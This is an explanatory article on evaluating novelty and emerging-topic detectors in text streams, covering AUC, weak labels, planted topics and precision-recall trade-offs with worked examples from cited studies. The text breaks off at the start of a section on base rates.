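# Scoring novelty detectors with AUC when labels are weak: ranking newly emerging documents and monitoring for distribution shift

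## What a novelty detector does and why its labels are weak

Novelty detection in text means finding, among documents that arrive over time, those that are unlike earlier ones. For example, a company might sort its customers' emails and complaints into fixed categories such as billing, meter readings and late repairs. Eventually customers start complaining about something no category covers, and the system files their messages under the closest existing one. The company wants to learn of the new problem while it is still small. Christophe, Velcin and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked in the research division of the French electricity company EDF, started from a problem of this kind in *How to detect novelty in textual data streams?*, which compares five detection methods.

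Evaluators usually test a detector by having it rank a set of documents, then using a statistic called AUC to measure how highly the new ones rank. They need to know which documents really were new, but very few text collections include this information. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, such as the subject tags that a newspaper's archivists attach to articles.

### Score, reference period and ranking

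A novelty detector gives each document a number called its novelty score. The higher the score, the less the document resembles those in the reference period, which is the stretch of past documents that defines what counts as already known. For the complaints, the reference period might be last year's mail.

Karkali, Rousseau and colleagues (2014), in *Using temporal IDF for efficient novelty detection in text streams*, use a sliding window. After each document is scored, it joins the window and the oldest document drops out. If the window is too short, events drop out while newspapers are still reporting them, and the next update looks new. A window that is too long holds more old articles that a new one could resemble by chance, so the new article may be mistaken for an update.

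Sorting the documents by score gives a ranking. A system in use also needs a threshold, a score above which it flags a document as novel, but one can judge the ranking before choosing a threshold.

### Outliers, first reports, emerging topics and shifts

The word "novelty" covers at least four different targets, and a detector that suits one can fail at another.

An outlier is a single document that differs markedly from the rest, such as a letter in the company's inbox that was meant for another firm. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that in outlier detection in the strict sense, all the observations are available at once, not some before others, and the majority defines what is normal.

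New event detection counts only the first report of an event as new. Kumaran and Allan (2004), in *Text Classification and Named Entities for New Event Detection*, give the example of a sinking oil tanker. The article that first reports the sinking is new, while later articles on the environmental damage or the salvage belong to the same topic and count as old, even if they contain a lot of new information. Each event therefore has exactly one right answer, which makes the task very demanding. In *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines*, Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues estimated that a detector that works by tracking every known topic would need tracking about twenty times better than what they had to miss fewer than 10% of first stories at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

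An emerging topic is a subject that is absent or very rare in the reference period and grows afterwards. The company with the complaints is looking for such topics, and every document in them is of interest, including the second and the fiftieth complaint about the same fault. Christophe and colleagues separate an emerging topic from noise by whether it later becomes a strong signal or stays weak, which nobody can observe on the day a document appears. Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia (2026), in *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers*, describe a French article of 25 April 2025 about storing hydrogen in German salt caverns. It fitted none of the existing topics in their collection of hydrogen news. By 9 May, a cluster of articles on underground hydrogen storage had formed, with the April article as an early member. Other outliers joined older topics or stayed alone. Zve and colleagues could predict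 many of these outcomes at publication time, mainly from how far an article lay from existing topics and how sparse its surroundings were, but they needed hindsight to label the training cases.

A distribution shift is a change over time in the whole population of inputs. Suppose the company raises its prices and billing complaints go from a tenth of the mail to half. The mail has changed a great deal, but each complaint looks familiar, so a detector that scores documents one at a time may give them all low scores. The misdirected letter is the opposite case, since it gets a very high score without any shift. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the classes change (a new kind of complaint), from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same (customers start to write by text message instead of letter). A related term, out-of-distribution (OOD), describes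 an input that comes from a different distribution than the data used to train or calibrate a model. Most research on OOD detection concerns new classes. People who monitor a deployed model often care about population shifts as well, so a detector that does well on emerging topics may not do well on their problem.

### A simple detector, step by step

One of the oldest detectors, still a standard point of comparison, treats a document as new if it lies far from its nearest neighbours among past documents. Allan and colleagues built it at the University of Massachusetts for a news-monitoring evaluation, and Christophe and colleagues included it among their five detectors.

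The first step turns each text into a list of numbers. The program drops very common words such as "the", reduces the others to their stems, and gives each remaining term a weight known as TF-IDF, for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In the version of Kumaran and Allan, the weight of a term in a document is

log(f + 1) × log((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)),

where f is how often the term occurs in the document, N is the number of documents seen so far and n is the number of those that contain the term. A rare term gets a large weight and a common one a small weight.

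The second step compares the new document with every past document by cosine similarity. For each pair, it multiplies the two weights of each shared term, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two weight lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The similarity is 1 for documents with the same terms in the same proportions and 0 for documents with no term in common. The last step takes the k most similar past documents, called the k nearest neighbours. With k = 1, the novelty score is 1 minus the highest similarity.

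Suppose a new complaint contains only the terms "bill", "meter" and "buzz", once each, after common words are removed. Among 1,000 past complaints, 400 contain "bill", 100 contain "meter" and none contains "buzz". With natural logarithms, the second factor of the weight is 0.92 for "bill", 2.30 for "meter" and 7.60 for "buzz". (The first factor is the same for every term that occurs once, so it cancels.) The most similar past complaint consists of "bill", "meter" and "late", which occurs in 50 past complaints and has a weight of 2.99. The two texts share two of their three terms, but their cosine similarity is only 0.20 because the unshared term "buzz" has a much larger weight than the others, so the novelty score is 0.80.

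Allan and colleagues called a news story new if its similarity to the nearest past story was below 0.21. The buzzing meter would barely count as new by that rule. The rule was sensitive to the choice of threshold even on the data they used to tune it. Raising the threshold from 0.21 to 0.22 increased their combined error score for misses and false alarms from 0.65 to 0.73.

The choice of k determines which kind of novelty the detector can find. If k = 1 and new mail is continually added to the reference period, the second complaint about a buzzing meter gets a low score because it lies close to the first. That is the desired result when looking for first reports, but not when looking for an emerging topic. In simulated streams, Christophe and colleagues found that performance held up for longer with a larger k and began to fall once about k documents of the new topic had appeared. Keeping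 the reference period fixed avoids this problem because later complaints are compared only with last year's mail.

The method makes predictable mistakes. Kumaran and Allan give the example of a report on a huge dinosaur nesting site in Argentina, for which the closest past story was about a California hospital scanning fossil eggs from China. The events were unrelated, but "dinosaur" and "eggs" are rare words with large weights, so the new story looked old. An article can also look new when it tells a familiar story in unfamiliar words. Kumaran and Allan describe cosine similarity as a substitute for a human notion of newness.

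### Counting how good a ranking is

Suppose someone does know which documents are novel. Ten documents come in, and the detector puts the three novel ones at ranks 1, 4 and 6. The base rate, the share of all documents that are novel, is 0.3. If the company flags every document down to a given rank, the true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of the novel documents that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of the other documents that it flags. Precision is the share of the flagged documents that are novel.

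| Flag down to rank | Document at this rank | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | novel | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | other | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| 3 | other | 1/3 | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| 4 | novel | 2/3 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| 5 | other | 2/3 | 3/7 | 2/5 |
| 6 | novel | 1 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| 7 | other | 1 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| 8 | other | 1 | 5/7 | 3/8 |
| 9 | other | 1 | 6/7 | 1/3 |
| 10 | other | 1 | 1 | 3/10 |

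Each row is a different compromise between missed novelties and false alarms. AUC combines all the rows into one number, the chance that a randomly picked novel document scores above a randomly picked other document, with ties counting half. Three novel documents and seven others make 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The novel document at rank 1 scores above all seven others, the one at rank 4 scores above five, and the one at rank 6 scores above four. The novel document therefore scores higher in 7 + 5 + 4 = 16 of the 21 pairs, and the AUC is 16/21, or 0.76.

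AUC stands for "area under the curve", and some authors write AUROC. The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. In the table, the false-positive rate rises seven times, by 1/7 each time, and the true-positive rates at those steps are 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The area is their sum divided by seven, which is again 16/21. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the general argument that the area equals the pair-counting probability.

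An AUC of 1 means that every novel document ranks above every document that isn't novel. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that this holds whatever the share of novel documents. An AUC below 0.5 means that novel documents tend to rank below the others. Reversing the ranking would change an AUC of 0.24 into 0.76, but the test is no longer fair if someone does this only after looking at the labels. An AUC of 0.76 does not mean that the detector classified 76% of the documents correctly, because it doesn't classify any documents until someone sets a threshold.

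Research papers differ on whether novel or normal items are the positive class. Yang and colleagues describe evaluations in which normal items are the positives and the score measures normality. This choice doesn't affect the AUC, because swapping the classes and reversing the score cancel out, but it does change precision.

### Why people cannot simply mark the novel documents

One remedy is to pay people to read the documents and mark the new ones. *Novelty Detection* (Soboroff and Harman, 2005) describes a similar effort, the Novelty Track that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran from 2002 to 2004 at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). From the start, the organisers asked assessors to mark sentences rather than whole documents, because nearly every document contains something new, particularly in news. The assessors first marked the sentences relevant to a topic,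 then marked which of those added something they had not yet read.

In the first year, 2002, most of the assessors had neither written the topics nor chosen the documents. For the median topic, they judged only 2% of the sentences relevant and marked 93% of those as novel. Soboroff and Harman advise against using that year's data. In the following years, the assessors wrote their own topics, and a second person judged each topic independently. Of the sentences that the first assessor marked as novel, the second also marked 56% in 2003 and 35% in 2004 (medians across topics). Agreement on relevance was higher, at 69% and 60%. Part of the gap arises because a judge of novelty has to remember everything read so far.

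People can agree on what is novel if the question is narrower. In *TAP-DLND 1.0*, Ghosal, Salam and colleagues (2018) collected reports on 223 news events, mostly from English-language Indian newspapers. For each event, they picked three early articles to represent what the reader already knew. Annotators read those three, then marked each further article on the event as novel or non-novel, leaving out cases they were unsure about. Their agreement was 0.82 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The resulting dataset has 2,736 novel and 2,704 non-novel articles.

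These labels are reasonably good, but they record only whether an article adds enough to three particular others. All the articles cover an event that is already known, half of them are novel, and the hard cases have been removed. None of this is true of a stream in which a new subject slowly appears.

One method's results show how much the definition of novelty matters. Karkali and colleagues score a document by how rare its terms have been in recent news. On their own collection, where the novel article is the first one in each cluster of related stories, this beat all the methods they compared it with. When Ghosal and colleagues tried the same idea on their corpus, it labelled 54% of the articles correctly, barely better than chance, while a measure based on cosine similarity reached 70%. Some of that drop may be due to the reference set, since term rarity is a crude measure when computed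 from only three articles. But a method must also behave differently to score well on each corpus, and neither result is strong evidence about emerging topics.

### Four defects of the labels

For emerging topics, then, evaluators fall back on labels made for another purpose. These labels are weak ground truth because they are only a proxy for novelty, and some are wrong or missing. Christophe and colleagues used the subject categories of New York Times articles, such as football or elections, after checking that the chosen category was absent from the reference period. Documents tagged with the category counted as novel, and untagged documents counted as not novel. They conceded that this was "not such a strong ground truth" and gave that as their reason for reporting AUC.

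Even a perfectly applied tag records what an article is about, not whether it is new. If football is the category treated as novel, a routine match report from the third year of coverage counts as novel, while an article outside the category counts as old even if it describes something no newspaper has printed before. Other proxies for novelty also have flaws. Gracia (2026) treats a medical research topic as a success in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* if its yearly number of publications triples within three years and reaches 100, but admits that an old, generic topic can pass this test just by growing.

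Some collections also lack labels for most of their documents. Karkali and colleagues report that annotators labelled about 4,500 (1.6%) of the 278,109 English articles in TDT5, a standard news collection for first-story detection. They note that in most collections of this kind, there is almost no guarantee that the true first story of an event is labelled. If an evaluator counts unlabelled articles as non-novel, correctly flagging an unlabelled first story counts as a false alarm.

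Some tags are plainly wrong. Karkali and colleagues built their own collection from clusters that Google News's software had formed, and people had to correct them. One cluster mixed 22 articles on a European antitrust investigation of Microsoft with 11 on the release date of Windows 8, so it contained two first stories, but the automatic labels would have marked only one. The annotators split some clusters, merged others and discarded those they could not repair, which reduced 673 clusters to 555 and removed more than a third of the 3,300 articles. The effect of such errors on an AUC depends on whether they are related to the detector's scores.

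Finally, positives are few. Gracia found that about one in 70 of the research topics tracked in PubMed, the large index of medical literature, met the test for success, and it took three years to label each topic. With so few positives, a single document can change the AUC a lot. In the ten-document example, if the novel document at rank 6 had been at rank 10, the AUC would have been 0.57 instead of 0.76.

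Positives become even scarcer when evaluators try to clean up the labels. Zve and colleagues ran their labelling procedure with eleven language-embedding models, because different models identified different outliers as the start of a topic. Their hydrogen corpus had 544 positives when one model was enough to assign a positive label, 83 when four models had to agree, and 6 when eight had to agree. With only 6 positives, the results varied widely from one test split to the next.

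## How to plant a new topic in a corpus

Because archives rarely record what was new, evaluators often introduce a topic into a stream of documents at a time they choose, then test whether a detector ranks the topic's documents highly. A topic introduced this way is an injected novelty. Evaluators can instead let topics form by themselves and label the documents in hindsight, as Zve and colleagues did from daily snapshots of a news stream. This keeps the stream realistic, but the evaluator can't choose how fast a topic grows or how much it differs from older ones.

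Ready-made test data are scarce. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023) reviews 48 papers on text streams that change over time. Only two mention data with labelled changes, and in one of these the changes were artificial.

Evaluators can generate the new documents, withhold a category from the reference period, release a category's documents on a new schedule, or treat one class of a labelled dataset as the anomaly.

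### Generating the documents

Generating every document gives the evaluator the most control. In their 2019 study, Christophe and colleagues represented a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in a vocabulary of 10,000. Their program built a stream in three steps:

1. Assign each document a single topic.
2. Draw 100 words at random according to that topic's probabilities.
3. Sort the documents so that each topic's volume over time follows a chosen pattern.

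Each dataset has ten topics. Nine keep a constant volume, and the tenth, the new one, follows one of nine time patterns. Three patterns are cyclical, three rise slowly like an emerging topic, and three burst and fade like an event. The evaluator knows the topic of every document, so no label is wrong. They also know the new topic's 100 most probable words and can check whether a detector picks them out.

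The simulation also controls how different the new topic is from the old ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the new topic gives word w the probability p(w) and an old topic gives it q(w), the divergence of the new topic from the old one is

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)),

where the sum runs over all words in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the two topics are identical and grows as the new topic favours words that are rare in the old one. Suppose there are only three words, "bill", "meter" and "buzz". The old topic gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new topic 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is −0.18 − 0.09 + 0.80 = 0.54 (the three terms are rounded), and nearly all of it comes from "buzz". Swapping the two topics gives 0.41, so anyone who reports a divergence should also report its direction and the base of the logarithm.

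Christophe and colleagues used six divergences between 0.01 and 0.99. The smallest makes it nearly impossible to detect single documents from the new topic. When words are drawn independently, the average evidence for a document's topic, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, is the divergence times the number of words, so 100 words at 0.01 give 1. Even a detector that knew both topics' word probabilities would typically find a new document only about 2.7 times as likely under the new topic as under the old one. At 0.1, the ratio for the same number of words is about 22,000. Real detectors need larger differences because they have to learn the old topics from data and don't know the new one. In the simulation, detection generally got worse as the topics moved closer together, although two weak detectors did best at 0.1.

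This control makes the corpus less realistic. The documents have no word order, so they cannot be used to test detectors that rely on context, and the old topics never change. Christophe and colleagues suggest that the simplified generation may be one reason for the low scores in their simulation.

Others generate readable text. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses a script that writes twelve weeks of computer security logs. Failed logins through the identity service Okta increase between weeks 4 and 8, records of data access switch from one storage service to another in week 6, and vulnerability scans become rarer after week 8. The paper also uses 849,579 real log-on and log-off records, but their text varies too little to be used for scoring trend detection.

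Another method is to add artificial material to a real corpus. In *Identifying Emerging Concepts in Large Corpora*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) randomise a baseline corpus so that, on average, it contains no coherent concepts of its own, and then introduce new concepts artificially. This lets them measure recall, which they consider impossible to do reliably on real text because nobody can list every concept that emerged in it. Experts may not even agree on whether, for example, the attack on Pearl Harbor is a separate concept from the Pacific battles of the Second World War. Ma and Nyarko warn that results on such data may not carry over to ordinary human-written documents. In particular, a detector may pick up the style of the artificial documents instead of their subject.

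### Withholding a category

Real articles avoid the problem of artificial style. For their second test, Christophe and colleagues used an archive of 1.8 million New York Times articles with subject tags, of which they took the first four years. The procedure is simple:

1. Pick a category, such as theatre.
2. Delete every article with that tag from 1987, and use the rest of the year as the reference period.
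3. Build the detector's representation of the past from that reference period.
4. Run the detector on 1988 to 1990 with the category back in place, and treat its tagged articles as novel.

The evaluator controls when the topic arrives and which tagged articles the detector has already processed. The text, dates and surrounding news are real.

The evaluator can't control how the topic grows. Theatre returns in January 1988 at whatever volume the newspaper was printing, rather than building up from one review over the next two years, and a seasonal subject such as football still follows its season. The test is therefore closer to finding a subject that is missing from the history than to finding one that is emerging.

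The deletion also depends on accurate tags. If an archivist forgot to tag a theatre review in 1987, it stays in the reference period and makes later reviews look familiar. Neighbouring categories have a similar effect, since film reviews also discuss actors and directors. Early articles on a really new subject often explain it, but journalists writing in 1988 assumed that readers knew what theatre was. A withheld category therefore contains few of these explanations, which might otherwise help a detector.

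Garcia, Koerich and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for Generating Drift in Text Streams*, delete three randomly chosen years from a stream of customer reviews instead of withholding a topic. Texts from before and after each gap become adjacent, which tests for changes in how people write. Their three other methods do not plant a topic either. Two reassign the labels, for example by exchanging one-star and five-star ratings after the 50,000th review, but leave the text unchanged, so a novelty detector that uses only the text has no change to detect. The third replaces adjectives with their opposites, turning "good prices and friendly service" into "bad prices and unfriendly service", which changes the opinion but not the subject. A dataset with labelled drift therefore does not necessarily test novelty detection.

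### Re-timing a category

To control growth as well, an evaluator can take a category's real documents and release them on a new schedule. Christophe, Velcin and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring geometrical properties of word embeddings*, used a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The number of documents released at time step t is

n(t) = K / (1 + α × e^(−rt)),

where K is the final volume, r sets the speed and α shifts the curve in time. They set α to 1, which puts half the final volume at t = 0. They called r = 0.3 slow, r = 0.5 normal and r = 1.0 fast.

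Suppose the final volume is 100 articles per month. At the normal rate, five months before the midpoint, e^(2.5) is 12.2, so the schedule releases 100 / 13.2, or about 8 articles. The full schedule looks like this:

| Months from midpoint | Slow (r = 0.3) | Normal (r = 0.5) | Fast (r = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| −5 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| −2 | 35 | 27 | 12 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 65 | 73 | 88 |
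| 5 | 82 | 92 | 99 |
| 10 | 95 | 99 | 100 |

The climb from 10% to 90% of the final volume takes about 15 months at the slow rate, 9 at the normal rate and 4 at the fast rate. Because the curve is symmetrical, each schedule uses 1,050 articles before rounding over the 21 months from −10 to 10, so an evaluator can change the speed without changing the number of positives. The curve never reaches zero, and the slow schedule already adds five articles per month ten months before the midpoint. If the topic is supposed to be absent from the reference period, the evaluator has to cut off the start of the curve.

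The main drawback is that the articles lose their true dates. A film review from 2004 may be placed in 1996 and mention actors who were not yet known. A detector could then flag the article because of those names, and the flag would be scored as a detection of the topic.

An alternative to logistic growth is to switch topics on and off at random. *Merging Embedded Topics with Optimal Transport for Online Topic Modeling* (2025) does this at every time step for each of five topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts. The active topics' shares always add up to 1, so when one topic disappears, the others grow. This design is good for testing how a method handles topics that come and go, but less suited to testing emergence, because a topic may well be active from the start. If the chance of being active is one half, a topic has only a one-in-eight chance of being absent from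 the first three steps.

### What the 2021 re-timing study found

The detector in the 2021 study, CEND, looks for new words rather than new documents. It uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar contexts close together. At each time step, it updates the embeddings with the latest documents and measures how far each word has moved. Christophe and colleagues had noticed that words from a slowly emerging topic tend to move less as they become more frequent. The word "film" did this when they re-timed the film category. In one type of embedding, "terrorism" did the opposite after the attacks of September 2001, moving more as it became more frequent. CEND flags a word when the correlation between its frequency and its movement over the last few time steps is far below the vocabulary average.

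The CEND experiments used two corpora. One had about 300,000 New York Times articles from 1995 to 2005, with monthly time steps, a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 13 categories to re-time. The other had 8,337 scientific abstracts from 1990 to 2005, with yearly steps, a vocabulary of 5,000 words and four categories to re-time. Each experiment re-timed one category, left the others as they were, and was repeated five times with the documents shuffled differently.

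The words a detector should find were the 100 that best distinguished each category, according to a simple classifier trained on the whole dataset. This ground truth is also weak because it includes words that are common elsewhere, such as "system" and "performance" for database research and "party" for politics.

The table gives the averages at the normal rate. CEND appears twice, once with skip-gram embeddings and once with singular value decomposition (SVD) embeddings. The F-measure combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

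| Detector | Times: F | Times: precision | Times: recall | Abstracts: F | Abstracts: precision | Abstracts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEND, SVD | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| CEND, skip-gram | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TopicSketch | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ET-EPM | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| HUPC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
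| TF-IDF | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

TF-IDF here raises an alert when a term's weight crosses a threshold. TopicSketch tracks the speed and acceleration of word frequencies, and HUPC and ET-EPM look for word patterns in social media posts. The scores look low because the task is hard. Flagging words at random would give a precision of 0.005 on the newspaper and 0.02 on the abstracts. CEND had the highest F-measure on both corpora, but TopicSketch had higher precision on the newspaper because it raised fewer alerts.

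CEND's lead depended on the speed of the planted topic. On the newspaper corpus, with the slow rate, its two versions scored 0.32 and 0.36, against 0.19 for the best competitor. With the fast rate, they scored 0.26 and 0.27 and TopicSketch scored 0.28, so TopicSketch would have won a test that used only the fast rate. Christophe and colleagues conclude that finding slow topics and finding events are different tasks. They also tuned CEND's window and threshold on these same corpora, which probably raised its scores somewhat.

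The study includes a control group in which the category's documents arrive according to a noisy signal instead of the logistic curve, so no topic emerges. On this control, CEND's precision fell to 0.02 on both corpora, and its recall fell to 0.04 on the newspaper and 0.02 on the abstracts. This is good evidence that CEND responds to the planted growth and not just to the category's vocabulary. The study reports the control only for CEND, so it is unclear how many of the other detectors' correct alerts were responses to the planted growth.

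Christophe and colleagues also ranked words by how many alerts each received and computed an AUC from the ranking. The AUC was 0.82 for theatre in the newspaper. In the abstracts, it was 0.71 for database research and 0.79 for theory. They give no AUCs for the competing detectors, so we can't tell from these numbers whether CEND ranks words better.

The AUCs are also hard to reconcile with the table. A target word that never triggers an alert can at best tie with other words that never do. If ties count half, the AUC cannot exceed (1 + recall) / 2. The best mean recall on the abstracts was 0.36, which would limit the mean AUC to 0.68, but the study reports 0.70 to 0.85 for those categories. The AUCs may come from a different rate of emergence or a different treatment of ties.

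### Declaring one class to be the anomaly

The easiest design needs no time stamps. The evaluator takes a text classification dataset and labels one or more of its classes as anomalous. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) does this with eight datasets. In 20 Newsgroups, for example, posts offering things for sale are anomalous and the other 19 groups are normal. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, messages from two very busy accounts are normal, and messages from accounts with only one email are anomalous.

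*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses spam, fake news and offensive language as anomalies and removes most of them until about 3% of the documents are anomalous. This makes the anomalies realistically rare but leaves few of them, with only 21 among 641 documents in the smallest dataset. The detector is given all the data, including the anomalies, whereas some studies train it only on normal documents.

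The choice of normal class changes the task. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 30 detection methods, also uses 20 Newsgroups, but its setup is nearly the reverse of Xiao and Fan's. It sorts the posts into six broad subjects, treats one as normal and thins out all the others to 5% of the data. Its normal class is therefore narrow and its anomalies are spread over many subjects, whereas Xiao and Fan use a narrow anomaly and a very varied normal class. *ADBench* uses each subject in turn as the normal class and averages the results, which at least prevents one lucky choice from deciding the outcome.

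These datasets have many labelled documents and are easy to reuse. But they don't include periods before and after a topic appears, so they can't show whether a detector can find a topic while it is small. Some of the anomalies are not new subjects. The film review datasets of Xiao and Fan treat positive reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalies, and in one of these datasets 62.5% of the test documents are negative. A detector of emerging topics shouldn't be expected to rank negative reviews highly, so we would learn little about its usefulness from a low score on these datasets.

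### Generating anomalies from real data

Another group of designs combines real data with generated anomalies. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, start from tables of numbers such as medical measurements. They fit a statistical model to the normal rows and generate new normal rows from it. They then change the model in a specific way and generate outliers from the changed version. Their three types of outlier, and a fourth that Han and colleagues add, work as follows:

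- Local outliers lie just outside a cluster of normal points. The generator describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and multiplies their variances and covariances by 5.
- Dependency outliers have ordinary values in an unusual combination, such as a very tall person with a very low weight. The generator keeps the distribution of each column but removes the relationships between columns.
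- Global outliers can lie anywhere. The generator draws each value evenly from a range slightly wider than that of the data.
- Clustered anomalies, the type from ADBench, form a tight group away from the normal points. The generator multiplies the average values of the normal clusters by 5.

To check realism, Steinbuss and Böhm replaced the normal rows in the training data with generated ones and tested whether a classifier still recognised real outliers. With the cluster model, the typical loss in performance was close to zero. Because the evaluator knows both models, they can also calculate how well an ideal detector could do. This may show that a low score is the best any detector could achieve, for example because many generated outliers are practically identical to normal points.

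A generator can favour detectors that resemble it. Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that a detector based on the same type of statistical model as the generator has an unfair advantage, and suggest leaving such detectors out. Even among the others, the type of outlier largely determines the ranking. A detector that compares each point with its five nearest neighbours did best on local and dependency outliers and worst on global ones. Han and colleagues likewise found that methods do well when their assumptions match the type of anomaly. They present this as a reason to choose a detector to suit the task, but it also means that an evaluator's choice of generator can determine which detector ranks first.

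The same concern applies to the 2019 simulation. One of its five detectors, OLDA, is a topic model, so it also treats topics as lists of word probabilities. That should have helped it, but it scored poorly.

For text, these methods are more useful as an example than as a ready-made tool. Han and colleagues left their text datasets out of this part of the benchmark because each document is represented by 768 numbers, and fitting a realistic model to that many columns is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

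### New to the stream, familiar to the model

All the designs that use real text share a problem if the detector relies on a pretrained embedding model. The topic is new to the stream, but the model's training data already included plenty of text about it. Deleting theatre from the 1987 articles, for example, doesn't remove what the model learned about theatre during pretraining.

The 2019 study avoided this problem because its detectors used word counts and started from data without the withheld topic. The problem is common in newer work. Han and colleagues turn text into numbers with BERT, a language model trained on books and the English Wikipedia. Xiao and Fan use BERT and several larger models, and five of their test sets are derived from Wikipedia. BERT may well have been trained on the same articles that count as anomalies in these tests.

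The effect on the score is hard to predict, but the score is likely to be too high. A model that knows theatre can place reviews of unfamiliar plays close together and away from politics. If the subject were new to the model, it might scatter the documents or place them with those on an older subject. A good result on a withheld topic therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on a disease or product that didn't exist when the model was trained.

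Later processing can leak information too. Ma and Nyarko reduce their embeddings to a two-dimensional map, which they fit to sentences from all periods at once so that positions are comparable from year to year. This is sensible for studying a finished corpus, but a live system would have to fit the map before the new topic arrived.

To limit the problem, the evaluator can choose a topic that arose after the model's training data ended, or train the embeddings only on the reference period. If neither is practical, a word-count detector run on the same test is a useful comparison, because it is built only from reference-period data.

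### What to record about a planted topic

A score on an injected novelty depends on the evaluator's choices, so readers need to know them. The most obvious is speed, because it changed the winner in the 2021 study. For a logistic schedule, readers need the rate, the length of a time step and the position of the midpoint. A rate of 0.5 means about nine months of growth with monthly steps but about nine years with yearly ones.

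The distance from known topics matters just as much. In a simulation, the evaluator sets it directly. For a real category, the evaluator can estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence from word counts in the planted documents and the reference period. A planted word missing from the reference period would make the divergence infinite, so evaluators usually add a small amount to every count. Naming the most similar category left in the reference period also helps.

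The evaluator should record the topic's share of the stream at each time step, not just overall. If the rest of the stream has 2,000 articles per month, a topic that reaches 100 per month grows from almost nothing to nearly 5% of the stream. Many detectors rely on anomalies being rare. When Han and colleagues copied the anomalies in their datasets up to six times, the AUC of methods that use no labels fell by 16% in the median case. An average over the whole period can hide that a detector worked well early and then failed, or the reverse.

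Finally, the evaluator should list every topic tried and explain how they were chosen, because results vary greatly between topics. In the 2019 study, the AUC of the nearest-neighbour detector ranged from 0.26 for football to 0.74 for theatre. The 2021 study re-timed 17 categories five times each, which makes 85 runs per setting, but the repeats measure only how much the results depend on the order of the documents. The sample size is still 17 for judging how a detector would do on the next new topic.

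## Choosing the measure: AUC or precision and recall

Christophe and colleagues (2019) used precision and recall for the simulated streams but AUC for the newspaper articles. They said they chose AUC because the tags were weak and because it summarises how well a detector ranks tagged documents ahead of the others.

This explanation combines two arguments. The first, that AUC copes better with doubtful labels, depends on the kind of errors the labels contain. The second, which this section takes up, is that the ranking is what matters. That is a good reason not to rely on a single pair of precision and recall values, which describe only one threshold. In the simulated streams with a slowly emerging topic, for example, the nearest-neighbour detector had a precision between 0.60 and 0.86 but a recall of at most 0.055. It flagged very few documents, most of them correctly. A lower threshold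 would have found more of the topic but added an unknown number of false alarms, so we can't judge the ranking from these values.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also summarises the whole ranking, so an interest in ranking is not enough reason to choose AUC. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about which of the two to use when positives are rare, as novel documents usually are.

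### The two formulas

A precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises. Evaluators often estimate the area under it with average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the novel documents. In the earlier ten-document example, with novel documents at ranks 1, 4 and 6, these values are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.67.

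AUC and AUPRC are more alike than their definitions suggest, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). Let π be the base rate. For a threshold t, let FPR(t) be the false-positive rate and F(t) the share of all documents that the detector flags. Then

AUC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)],

where t takes the score of each novel document in turn. The second formula follows from the definition of precision. The flagged documents that are not novel make up (1 − π) × FPR(t) of all documents. Dividing by F(t) gives their share of the flagged documents, and precision is 1 minus that share.

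For the ten-document example, the ingredients are:

| Rank of novel document | FPR(t) | F(t) | FPR(t) / F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 4/10 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 6/10 | 0.71 |

The mean of the second column is 5/21, so the AUC is 16/21, or 0.76, as before. The mean of the last column is 0.48. Multiplying this by 0.7 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an average precision of 0.67.

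The important difference is that AUPRC divides by F(t). In AUC, each false positive ranked above a novel document lowers the score by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. In AUPRC, the reduction is larger near the top, where F(t) is small. A false positive that pushes the first novel document from rank 1 to rank 2 halves the precision at that document, while one that pushes a novel document from rank 99 to rank 100 lowers the precision there by only 1% of its value.

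### What the base rate does to each measure

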